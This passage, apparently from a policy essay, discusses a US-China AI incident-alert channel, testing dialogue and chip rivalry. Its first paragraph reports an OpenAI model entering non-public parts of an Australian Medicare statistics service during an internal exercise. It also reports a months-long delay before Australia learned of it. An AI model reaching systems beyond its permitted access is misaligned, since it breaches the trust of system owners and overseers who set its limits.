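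A government can also report only what it knows. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). If the model had entered a Chinese system instead, the channel could not have carried a report of the breach for three months unless OpenAI had told Washington sooner than it told Australia.

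American lab leaders will learn little about Chinese developers' intentions from a line between the two governments, but they could learn more from the dialogue. Bessent expects the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, which might show whether Chinese developers are as careless as Amodei thinks. China's public summary did not mention that subject. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who support the talks partly because they offer insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That also gives Beijing a good reason to say very little.

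Both governments also want to keep competing. Trump agreed to the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he spoke against global rules for AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Three days before that meeting, his administration tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The incident channel might survive these disputes because it requires little of either side, as the Indian and Pakistani lists have. But China's hotlines with the United States have often gone unanswered in a crisis, and nobody will know whether this one is different until someone uses it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where they could at least agree on who will answer the calls.
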